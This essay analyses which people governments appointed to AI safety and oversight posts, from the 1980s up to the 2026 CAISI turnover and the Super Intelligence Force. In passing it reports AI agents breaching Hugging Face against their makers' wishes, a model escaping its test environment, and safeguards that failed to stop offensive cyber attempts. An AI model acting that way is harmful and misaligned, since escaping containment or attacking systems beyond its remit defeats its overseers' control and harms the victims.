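In 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the shuttle booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers that an O-ring failure could kill a crew. He and his colleague Allan McDonald opposed launching Challenger and later told the investigating commission so. Their employer moved both of them to lesser work. After members of Congress objected, McDonald became head of the booster joint redesign, but Boisjoly left the company and never held a senior post at NASA. McDonald's case suggests that being right can lead to technical authority, though he gained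 his at a contractor and only with political protection.

After Deepwater Horizon, Frances Beinecke, who led a large environmental group that had long opposed more offshore drilling, got a seat on the commission. In these cases, people known for opposing a technology got at most advisory posts. The two people who got technical posts had identified a particular fault and could help fix it. Two people are too few to establish a rule, especially since many others must have reported faults that never caused an accident. But an AI safety specialist who wants a technical post could reasonably publish precise, checkable predictions about how systems will fail.

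### The worm that created no senior post

The Morris worm is the closest of the four to an AI incident, because the software did something its author apparently hadn't intended. Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released it on 2 November 1988. It spread between computers on its own, but he had set it to copy itself too often, so it overloaded the machines it infected. It reached 6,000 computers by a common estimate, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It destroyed no files and killed nobody, which puts it in the same size class as the Hugging Face breach.

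Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm within days, largely without waiting for the government to ask. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had paid for a permanent response team at Carnegie Mellon University, in an institute it already funded. Richard Pethia, who worked at the institute, became head of the team. The team collected reports of security flaws, warned the owners of computers and helped them recover, but it had no power to give orders.

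This was a good result for technical specialists. Governments and companies around the world copied the model, but it gave the specialists no power inside the government, partly because in 1988 most politicians had never used the internet and the problem seemed under control. The White House created its first senior post devoted to cybersecurity in October 2001, almost 13 years after the worm, and gave it to Richard Clarke. Eugene Spafford of Purdue, one of the worm's main analysts, joined a presidential advisory committee on information technology in 2003.

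## AI safety specialists who have already held government posts

Unlike the researchers who analysed the Morris worm, some AI safety specialists got government jobs before anything had gone badly wrong. Their careers show the posts a specialist can get in fairly calm times, the baseline a warning shot would have to improve on. The table lists eight people who worked at Britain's AI institute, in Joe Biden's White House or at the US testing centre, CAISI.

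| Person | Post | Kind of post | Route in | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the UK taskforce, then of the institute, from June 2023 | Technical, with its own budget | The prime minister chose him | Still chair in 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist, at the UK institute | Technical | Came from Google DeepMind | Still there in 2025 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer at the UK institute | Technical, and from 2025 also advisory | Came from OpenAI | Still there in 2025 |
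| Jason Matheny | Senior White House technology posts, March 2021 to June 2022 | Between advisory and deciding | Intelligence research, then a think tank | Left to run RAND |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute from February 2024 | Technical | Biden's White House staff | Left soon after Trump took office |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute from April 2024 | Technical | The commerce secretary named him | Unclear |
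| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI, April 2026 | Technical | The Commerce Department chose him | Lost the job within days |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI, April to July 2026 | Technical | Official in Trump's first term | Resigned |

Only Irving, Leung, Christiano and Burns had worked mainly on severe risks from AI before taking government posts. Matheny is a borderline case. Hogarth, Kelly and Fall weren't specialists by this definition, but they are included because governments put them above specialists or, in Fall's case, in place of one.

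### An investor with a hiring budget

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced Hogarth's appointment as chair of a new taskforce on 18 June 2023, 200 days after the release of ChatGPT. The taskforce had £100 million to spend on making advanced AI safe and reliable. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert listings website, and had since invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written an annual report on the state of AI. In April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay calling on the world to slow down the race to what he called "God-like AI". Many people published warnings about AI that spring, but very few of them had also built a company and knew the people running the AI laboratories, so his appointment doesn't prove that a well-timed public warning leads to a government post. I suspect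 the essay helped get Hogarth noticed and his business career made him easy to appoint.

Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Like James Killian, he had the specialists' trust but was not a specialist himself. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most advanced models.

His influence over hiring probably mattered most. In the taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, he wrote that his department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became the first research director. Leung joined that autumn from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance. She had earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Irving had led safety research at Google DeepMind. Before that, at OpenAI, he was lead author of a 2018 proposal to train AI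 systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge.

None of these researchers ran the institute day to day. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office. By 2025 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's advisory board combined two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, with the head of GCHQ and two other national security officials.

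The British specialists then kept their posts through a change of government, which most of their American counterparts did not have the chance to do. Labour took power in July 2024, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute the following February. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave her regular access to him. That post is the most exposed to politics of the British ones, because it depends on who is prime minister. Irving's job as chief scientist has more of the protection civil servants usually have.

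### Twelve years to the White House

Matheny came closer than any of the researchers to a post with the power to make decisions, but he took much longer. In 2007 he published a paper on the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk of human extinction. Two years later he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and he directed it from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created.

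When Matheny entered the White House in March 2021, he had spent about nine years in intelligence and two running a think tank that national security officials read. In the White House, he worked across the National Security Council and the president's science office. He could coordinate agencies and shape their policies, but the president and more senior officials made the final decisions. He left voluntarily in June 2022 and soon became chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government.

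Matheny had both relevant expertise and long government experience, the combination that prime ministers in party-centred countries favoured after 2008. It's hard to say which got him the job. His interest in catastrophic risks was unusual among intelligence officials, but a new administration could have appointed him for his experience at IARPA alone.

Matheny's time in office became controversial four years after it ended. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, examined how he had brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on exporting advanced chips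 to China.

The complaint rests on a chain of funding:

1. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's money.
2. The foundation's own money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.
3. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, in early 2021.
4. Anthropic later supported the chip controls that Buchanan had worked on.

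Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had made a broader version of this argument in 2024. He wrote to several federal agencies that AI staff on loan might be shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz.

The payment records weaken the complaint somewhat. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors were not paying for his White House work. The Washington Examiner also acknowledges that the ties don't prove donors dictated anything, since donors often fund people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

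I don't find the chain of funding persuasive as evidence of corruption. Anthropic was only months old when Buchanan arrived, and many people with no connection to Moskovitz supported restricting China's access to chips. But the criticism could affect appointments even if it is wrong. An official choosing among candidates in a hurry might see a link to the same foundation, expect similar articles, and pick somebody else. The story appeared on 17 April 2026, less than a week before the news that the Commerce Department had dropped Burns. No report connects the two events, but they happened in the same political climate.

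### A White House lawyer and an alignment researcher

The US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023, paired an insider with a specialist. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made Kelly its first director in February 2024. Kelly was a lawyer who had worked on economic policy in the White House and helped write Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. She knew the officials whose cooperation the institute needed. Earlier she had worked at a financial technology company, among other jobs, and her career had little to do with severe risks from AI.

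In April, Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety, with the job of designing and running tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that mattered to national security. NIST's announcement also lists Adam Russell as chief vision officer and Mara Campbell as acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Christiano is among the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR.

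In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that some unnamed NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. They worried that his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, would damage the institute's objectivity. His reputation made him an obvious candidate to people in AI safety, but it also made him look partisan to some of his future colleagues. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed him anyway, and her support was enough to overcome the resistance, at least while she was in office.

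Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration, and then joined Anthropic. That June the new administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, recalls that Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the change by saying censorship and regulation had for far too long been "used under the guise of national security". Kelly's institute had relied on an executive order that Trump revoked on his first day and on a department whose leadership he replaced. Her departure is therefore weak evidence of how well she did the job, since anyone in the post would probably have left.

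### Burns's four days

Burns is the only one of the eight specialists whom a government chose to run a whole institute rather than just its research. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he worked on using a language model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to find out what it treats as true. At OpenAI he led a study of whether a weak model could successfully supervise the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

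When the Commerce Department chose Burns, his last employer, Anthropic, was fighting the administration in court. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it couldn't use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

All the published accounts agree that the department picked Burns in April 2026 and then gave the job to Fall. They differ on whether Burns had started, who took the decision, and why:

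| | Accounts that follow the Washington Post | The Daily Signal's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had he started? | Yes, and he lasted four days | He was still in the onboarding process |
| Who decided? | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| Why? | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic | The department wanted to "move in a different direction" |

The Daily Signal's account comes from unnamed sources and a Commerce official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to a note at the end, an earlier version reported that Burns "would leave CAISI". The correction brought the story closer to the department's position that Burns had never fully started the job. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, takes the opposite view, describing Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure".

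The disagreement over whether Burns had started may be mostly about what counts as starting. New federal employees spend their first days on paperwork and briefings, so he could have been director while still in onboarding.

A later report makes it more believable that the White House was involved in the decision. In October, CNA relayed a senior Commerce official's claim that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. That would have been around mid-April, when the department was choosing and then dropping Burns. If the timing is right, Lutnick was already sharing control of the centre with the White House, and the department would have found a White House objection very hard to ignore.

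The Commerce Department never gave a reason, so there is no official alternative to the Anthropic explanation. But Burns's time at Anthropic was on his public profile, so the people who recruited him must have known about it. Probably, officials at Commerce didn't think it disqualified him, and people in the White House found out later and disagreed. A slower, more careful hiring process would have revealed the disagreement before the government offered him the job.

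Burns had done safety research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and there are no reports that anyone objected to his time at OpenAI. This is fairly good evidence that the problem was Anthropic rather than safety research. A similar researcher from OpenAI or a university might still have lost the job, since the administration may have had other doubts that it never had to voice.

The hostility to Anthropic also had limits. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using the company's new model, Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could get. The administration would accept Anthropic's technology when it was useful, but not a former employee in charge of judging AI models. There is a reasonable argument for that distinction, because as director of a testing centre he would have had to assess his old colleagues' products against those of their competitors.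 An administration worried mainly about impartiality could have asked him to stay out of decisions on Anthropic, but there is no sign that this one did.

### What Fall had that Burns lacked

Fall's career was in managing government science.

| | Burns | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent job | Technical staff at Anthropic | Vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, for almost four years |
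| Earlier government posts | None known | Director of the Energy Department's Office of Science; acting head of its advanced research agency; senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office |
| Service in Trump's first term | No | Yes |
| Work on severe risks from AI | His main field | None known |
| Time as director | About four days | About three months |

Fall had led work on national security and international affairs at the White House science office. He had held several defence jobs that normally require a security clearance, whereas Burns might have had to wait months to get one. In the second half of Trump's first term, Fall had also run the Office of Science, which had a budget of about $7 billion, some 700 times CAISI's.

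Fall clearly had stronger management experience than Burns. He lacked the experience inside the agency that Lewis linked to better results, but he had spent years in similar organisations. Burns clearly knew more about how advanced AI models fail. The department's statement praised Fall for "scientific leadership" and didn't mention AI safety. If the department had wanted both kinds of expertise, it could have made Burns chief scientist under Fall, much as Raimondo had put Christiano under Kelly. There is no report that anyone suggested this.

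Once in office, Fall had a narrowly technical role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes who influenced AI policy in June, when the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Lutnick signed the letter and then discussed access to AI models at the G7 summit. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who doesn't oversee AI testing, and Bessent and Cairncross were clashing over the response. Axios also lists Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as influential. None of these officials was an AI safety specialist. The article mentions Fall only as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the summit.

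The centre's tests may still have influenced the Commerce Department's decision to lift the restrictions after two to three weeks, although the people who ran them had no authority to make that decision. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said researchers from the centre had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in presenting the results that way. But Lutnick also said the company had addressed the government's concerns, and he would have had trouble judging that without technical staff.

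Fall had even less control over what the centre published. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd, a Republican, addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios rather than Fall or Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House was making the decisions. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that CAISI wasn't among the named participants.

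Fall resigned on 20 July. The administration gave no reason at first. A Commerce official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". That may be true, but nobody had said so in April, when the department announced him as "the next Director" of the centre. Khanna's letter refers to public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. I wouldn't treat either version as established. If Fall was forced out, his case would be more worrying for the centre than Burns's, because he lasted only about three months despite having the government experience, the record under Trump and the neutral employer that Burns lacked.

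### A vacancy that outlasted the summer

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director three weeks after being sworn in as head of NIST. The Commerce Department told Axios it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks".

It still had none on 8 November, 111 days later, according to ABC News, and no appointment had been reported by late November. The six emergency appointments from Vannevar Bush to Kate Bingham took a median of 35 days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because presidents and prime ministers badly wanted to fill those posts, and Raman could keep the centre running in the meantime. But that difference also makes the vacancy informative. It opened in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, so the government had a suitable technical post, a warning shot, and apparently a list of candidates whom Raman had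 been reviewing, but it didn't quickly appoint a specialist or anyone else.

Several explanations are possible. The administration was debating how much testing and oversight it wanted, and may have preferred to settle that before choosing a director. Good candidates may have declined. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year, and that turnover may have deterred researchers with secure jobs. Or the directorship may have lost much of its importance as officials closer to the president took over parts of the work. That supervision soon changed too. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross lost his post in November.

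Khanna argued that leaving the post empty was dangerous, because Chinese models were improving and one of them, Kimi K3, had reportedly escaped from a test environment in August. His letter also contains some evidence that the centre could function without a permanent head, since specialists below the director seem to have carried on testing while the leadership changed. In July, the centre's staff tested Kimi K3 with the UK institute and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

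### Who is missing from the list

All four strict specialists got technical posts, and Leung later added an advisory one, but none got a deciding post. In Britain and in Biden's institute, specialists led the research and someone with more government experience ran the organisation. Burns was the exception, and he lost the job almost immediately. If specialists began to direct these institutes after a warning shot and kept the job, that would break the pattern, while hiring more researchers below that level would mostly continue it.

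Being new also seems to make an organisation easier for specialists to enter. Hogarth and Raimondo were filling new posts, with money available and no existing staff to promote into them. Carlyle Michelson's job after Three Mile Island was also new. By 2026, the CAISI directorship was an established post that several officials wanted to control. A specialist hoping to enter government after an incident might therefore have a better chance at a newly created body than with a vacancy at an existing one.

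These generalisations are weak, partly because the posts are so new. Before 2023 neither country had an AI safety institute, and each institute has had only a few senior jobs. The cases also aren't independent. Christiano advised the British taskforce before he joined the American institute. He and Matheny were both early members of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board, Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving office, and Burns came to government from Anthropic. Half of the eight have therefore had a formal role at Anthropic before or after their government work. An administration in a dispute with the company could rule out a large part of the field without having any view on AI safety.

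The cases also lean towards people whom somebody had a reason to publicise. Sunak and Raimondo wanted attention for their new institutes and announced impressive recruits. Burns became known to the wider public because he lost his job. Most specialists who work in government are less visible. CNA's report doesn't name the three senior officials whom the White House planned to take from the centre in October, so we can't check how many of them had worked on AI safety.

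The political conditions weren't typical either. Sunak and Biden had already decided that advanced AI could be dangerous and had created institutes to study it, so they needed people who agreed, which is enough to explain why specialists did well under them. Trump's administration had a different view of AI but also initially chose a safety researcher, which suggests that technical ability can still get specialists an offer from a government that doesn't share their outlook. The department that made Burns the offer couldn't protect it.

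## Who was appointed after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 come closer to a direct test than any war or industrial accident. The problem was AI, AI safety specialists were available, and the Trump administration created new bodies to deal with it. The test is still weak because nobody died, a single administration made nearly all of the appointments, and only about four months passed between the July breach of Hugging Face and the latest changes in late November.

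### From Mythos to the November outages

The alarm began in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks. Hindustan Times reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped lead the government's response. He was a longtime Republican National Committee official, and senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a different kind of leader. Its statement *White House working group on AI* called for a government-wide group "led by impartial experts" to help decide what testing and safeguards models need before release.

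An executive order in June gave officials until 1 August to design voluntary reviews of advanced models. They met the deadline, but the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the result, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Also in June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for two to three weeks.

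OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face the following month. In September, a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. Trump then made a series of policy changes, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord that calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes it as voluntary and apparently without legal force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

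| Date in 2026 | Event | Senior posts created or filled |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Mythos proves able to carry out cyberattacks | Collin Burns briefly directs CAISI, then Chris Fall |
| June | Executive order on voluntary reviews; restrictions on Anthropic's models | None known |
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Arvind Raman becomes acting director of CAISI after Fall resigns |
| September | An Anthropic engineer resigns with a warning; six companies sign the accord | None known |
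| October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | A chair and three vice chairs |
| November | Computer outages disrupt flights, banks and government agencies | Trump picks a new national cyber director |

It's hard to say which of these events led to the Super Intelligence Force. Trump linked it to the accord, but El Cronista points out that he had already announced plans for a task force in September. The Associated Press suggests that the engineer's resignation contributed. If so, one employee's warning may have moved the president more than a real breach had two months earlier. He still gave the job to officials already in his administration.

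### Who is on the Super Intelligence Force

The White House released few details about the force at first, but the Wall Street Journal reported parts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the names. The last column of the table gives the post each person held when Trump announced the force.

| Person | Role on the force | Main background | Existing post |
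|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Corporate law, financial regulation, prosecution | Director of national intelligence (deciding) |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | Law | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (deciding) |
| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Technology business | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering (deciding) |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | Venture capital | Director of the Office of Personnel Management (deciding) |
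| JD Vance | Member | Law, venture capital, politics | Vice president (deciding) |
| Pete Hegseth | Member | Military service, television | Defence secretary (deciding) |
| Scott Bessent | Member | Investment | Treasury secretary (deciding) |
| Susie Wiles | Member | Political campaigns | White House chief of staff (deciding) |
| Richard Walters | Member | White House staff | Deputy chief of staff (between advisory and deciding) |
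| David Sacks | Outside participant | Technology investment | Co-chair of the president's science council (advisory) |
| Condoleezza Rice | Outside participant | Political science, foreign policy | None; secretary of state under George W. Bush |

None of these 11 people is an AI safety specialist. The published list is incomplete, so a specialist could be among the members the press hasn't named, though probably not in a prominent role.

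All nine officials already worked for Trump, so the force brought nobody new into government. Stan notes that the force has no statutory authority and no budget, which may partly explain this. That matters little to Hegseth or Ferguson, who can use their own staff and legal powers, but an outside researcher leading the force would have had no staff to direct. A president who wants a group that can act within days, without asking Congress, has a practical reason to choose people who already run agencies.

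This doesn't explain the choice of Sacks and Rice. Outside participants don't need an agency behind them, so a safety researcher could have taken one of those places without anyone giving up much. Rice was an academic expert before she entered government, but her field was the Soviet Union. No safety specialist was among the names reported for the advisory places either, which is stronger evidence than Clayton's appointment against the idea that a warning shot would bring specialists into senior posts.

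Clayton's role is unusual for an intelligence chief. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, then Wiles. Stephen Miller had replaced her by 19 November. The force's influence may therefore depend on how well Clayton gets on with Miller, who was not chief of staff when Clayton was chosen for it.

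Ferguson's position as a vice chair also makes it awkward for the force to recruit from METR, one of the best-known employers of AI safety specialists. His commission is investigating METR, OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their testing environments, and Stan reported in October that formal demands were likely within weeks. The investigation doesn't mean METR did anything wrong, and the commission may simply want its evidence.

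### A charter that leaves risk to the companies

The force's report is due within 120 days, a deadline that falls in the first half of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists what the report should cover: AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible effects of too much regulation. The force will look at dangers to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity threats.

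It also has to review how companies report hacks and breaches to the government. The charter suggests considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. AI safety specialists would be well qualified to help decide what counts as an attempt and how a laboratory would notice one. They may already be doing so without public knowledge, since the names of a task force's staff are rarely published.

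However, the officials behind the charter want the industry to keep the main responsibility for managing AI risk, and the force to recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing law. The government needs fewer technical staff if companies are responsible for finding and fixing the problems.

Clayton agrees with this approach. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in a CNBC interview four days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in AI development. He said that consumer protection law, product liability law and existing agencies could deal with harms, and compared AI to aviation, where the government had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison leaves out that the United States has an independent board to investigate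 plane crashes but none for AI accidents. A board for AI accidents would create technical posts that safety researchers could fill.

Democrats doubted that the force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it had no lasting strategy or authorisation from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public relations exercise. However, the charter allows Trump to extend the force's work beyond 120 days or move its functions to a government agency.

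### Asking the industry for a risk study

Trump also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on AI risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a council of up to 24 members from industry, academia and government who give the president evidence-based recommendations.

The first 13 members of the White House science council came largely from big technology companies. OnMSFT names Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies and the investor Marc Andreessen. Particle News' *White House names first 13 to rebooted science council* adds Safra Catz of Oracle and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. None of these eight had worked mainly on severe risks from AI.

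Trump created the council in January 2025, and Sacks had joined it as co-chair by June 2026, so its membership was probably not a response to the Hugging Face breach, though the decision to give it the risk study was. Two of its members, Huang and Zuckerberg, signed the September accord, in which their companies promised to supervise themselves. They know a lot about how AI companies work, but they have a financial interest in what the report recommends. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission dealt with a similar conflict by balancing supporters and critics of nuclear power, but the council's first 13 members show no sign of such a balance. Eleven seats were still free after the first announcement, so Trump had an easy way to add AI safety researchers.

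### Prosecutors and misuse

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes six tasks:

1. Organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI.
2. Stop investigations by different offices from getting in each other's way.
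3. Recommend which offences to prioritise.
4. Act as the department's main contact with Clayton's force.
5. Take over the work of an earlier AI task force, from January 2026, and coordinate civil lawsuits that the department brings.
6. Write guidance on prosecutions and advise on new laws.

Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss as the task force's leaders. Both report to the attorney general. The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division also have representatives on the task force.

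A machine learning researcher would be an unlikely choice to lead prosecutions at the Justice Department. The department described the threat as misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this description well because, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. A criminal case usually needs someone who intended or recklessly allowed the harm, but the hard part of the breach is explaining why the agents did something that nobody wanted. The department's task force may therefore concentrate on incidents that prosecutors already know how to handle.

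### When credentials started to matter

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence that a disruption can raise the value of expertise. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that a series of outages in November halted flights across the country, took down Microsoft Outlook worldwide and disrupted the National Security Agency's classified network. Customers of several banks also lost access. On 19 November, the White House chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross as national cyber director.

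One official told Axios that Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job", according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). But his credentials hadn't changed since the Senate confirmed him. The same president gave the post to a party official in 2025 and to a cybersecurity professional in 2026, and the main difference was that people had begun to notice failures. This fits the idea that a crisis makes incompetence more damaging to a president.

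Free Press Journal's *Who is Kirsten Davies, The New US National Cyber Chief?* lists Davies's senior technology and security jobs at Unilever, Estée Lauder, Barclays Africa, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Siemens. The Senate had confirmed her before she joined the Pentagon in December 2025, and the official who praised her credentials to Axios mentioned the confirmation in the same sentence. The confirmation mattered because Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, which leaves Trump little time to get a new person approved.

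The official explanation may not be the real one. Cairncross had been clashing with Bessent over the response to AI since at least June, when Axios reported that Bessent and his allies thought he lacked urgency. Removing him was also one of Miller's first tasks as chief of staff, and new chiefs of staff often want their own people. Some sources described the departure as amicable. But even if credentials were a pretext, the White House evidently thought the public would find the reason convincing, and it picked a successor who met the standard.

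According to the first reports, Trump planned to make Davies acting director. Four days later, Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), citing Axios, reported that Clayton would run the cyber office until the Senate voted on Davies's nomination, with Davies as a senior adviser in the meantime. The administration had found an expert it liked, but it still put an insider in charge first. Clayton now leads the intelligence community, the AI task force and, temporarily, the office that coordinates cybersecurity.

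The outages may not count as an AI incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information connecting the failures to each other or to an attacker. In Hindustan Times' *US tech outages*, Clayton blames system upgrades and warns of more trouble. Other reporting links the outages to AI indirectly, because companies were rushing to install patches for vulnerabilities that AI tools had found. An intelligence chief and a diplomat explained the failures to the public. Peter Haas's theory suggests that experts would fill that role, but any experts whom officials consulted stayed in the background.

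Another nomination suggests that the administration prefers security experts from industry. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a cybersecurity officer at the data company Palantir, to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and government agencies defend against cyberattacks. Senators questioned him closely about proposed budget and staff cuts, and his nomination faces obstacles. For AI safety specialists who want a government job, experience in computer security probably helps more than more alignment research, at least while officials treat rogue agents mainly as a hacking problem.

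### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

CAISSI is the most natural place for AI safety specialists in the US government, so changes there matter even without a new director. Its last permanent head, Fall, joined a Washington think tank in October, according to CSIS (2026). The three senior officials due to move to the White House would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, according to a report by the news site The Information that Reuters relayed in October. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

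This could be the best counterexample to the general pattern. If the three officials are specialists, the incidents moved people with technical knowledge closer to power without any public announcement. But the report didn't name them, and it isn't clear that they have moved. By 8 November, the Associated Press was describing only the informal reporting line. Cairncross, one of the two people who were supposed to manage them, then left. If the plan survives, Clayton may be their temporary boss.

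People who study the centre disagree on whether this is good for its work. Supporters think being close to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. The centre has already stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

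The halt also hurts the specialists who work there. Researchers build a reputation by publishing, so one whose results stay inside the White House can influence only the officials who read them. That may still be worthwhile if the officials act on the results. Killian's committee had considerable influence under Eisenhower even though much of its work was secret. But Killian could take a disagreement straight to the president, and there's no sign that anyone from CAISSI can do that.

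The government also has a lot of technical work that nobody is doing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way. Now that agents have broken into another company's systems, a method for checking every step seems an obvious thing for a testing centre to develop, and it would give safety researchers plenty to do.

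### Working for everyone but the government

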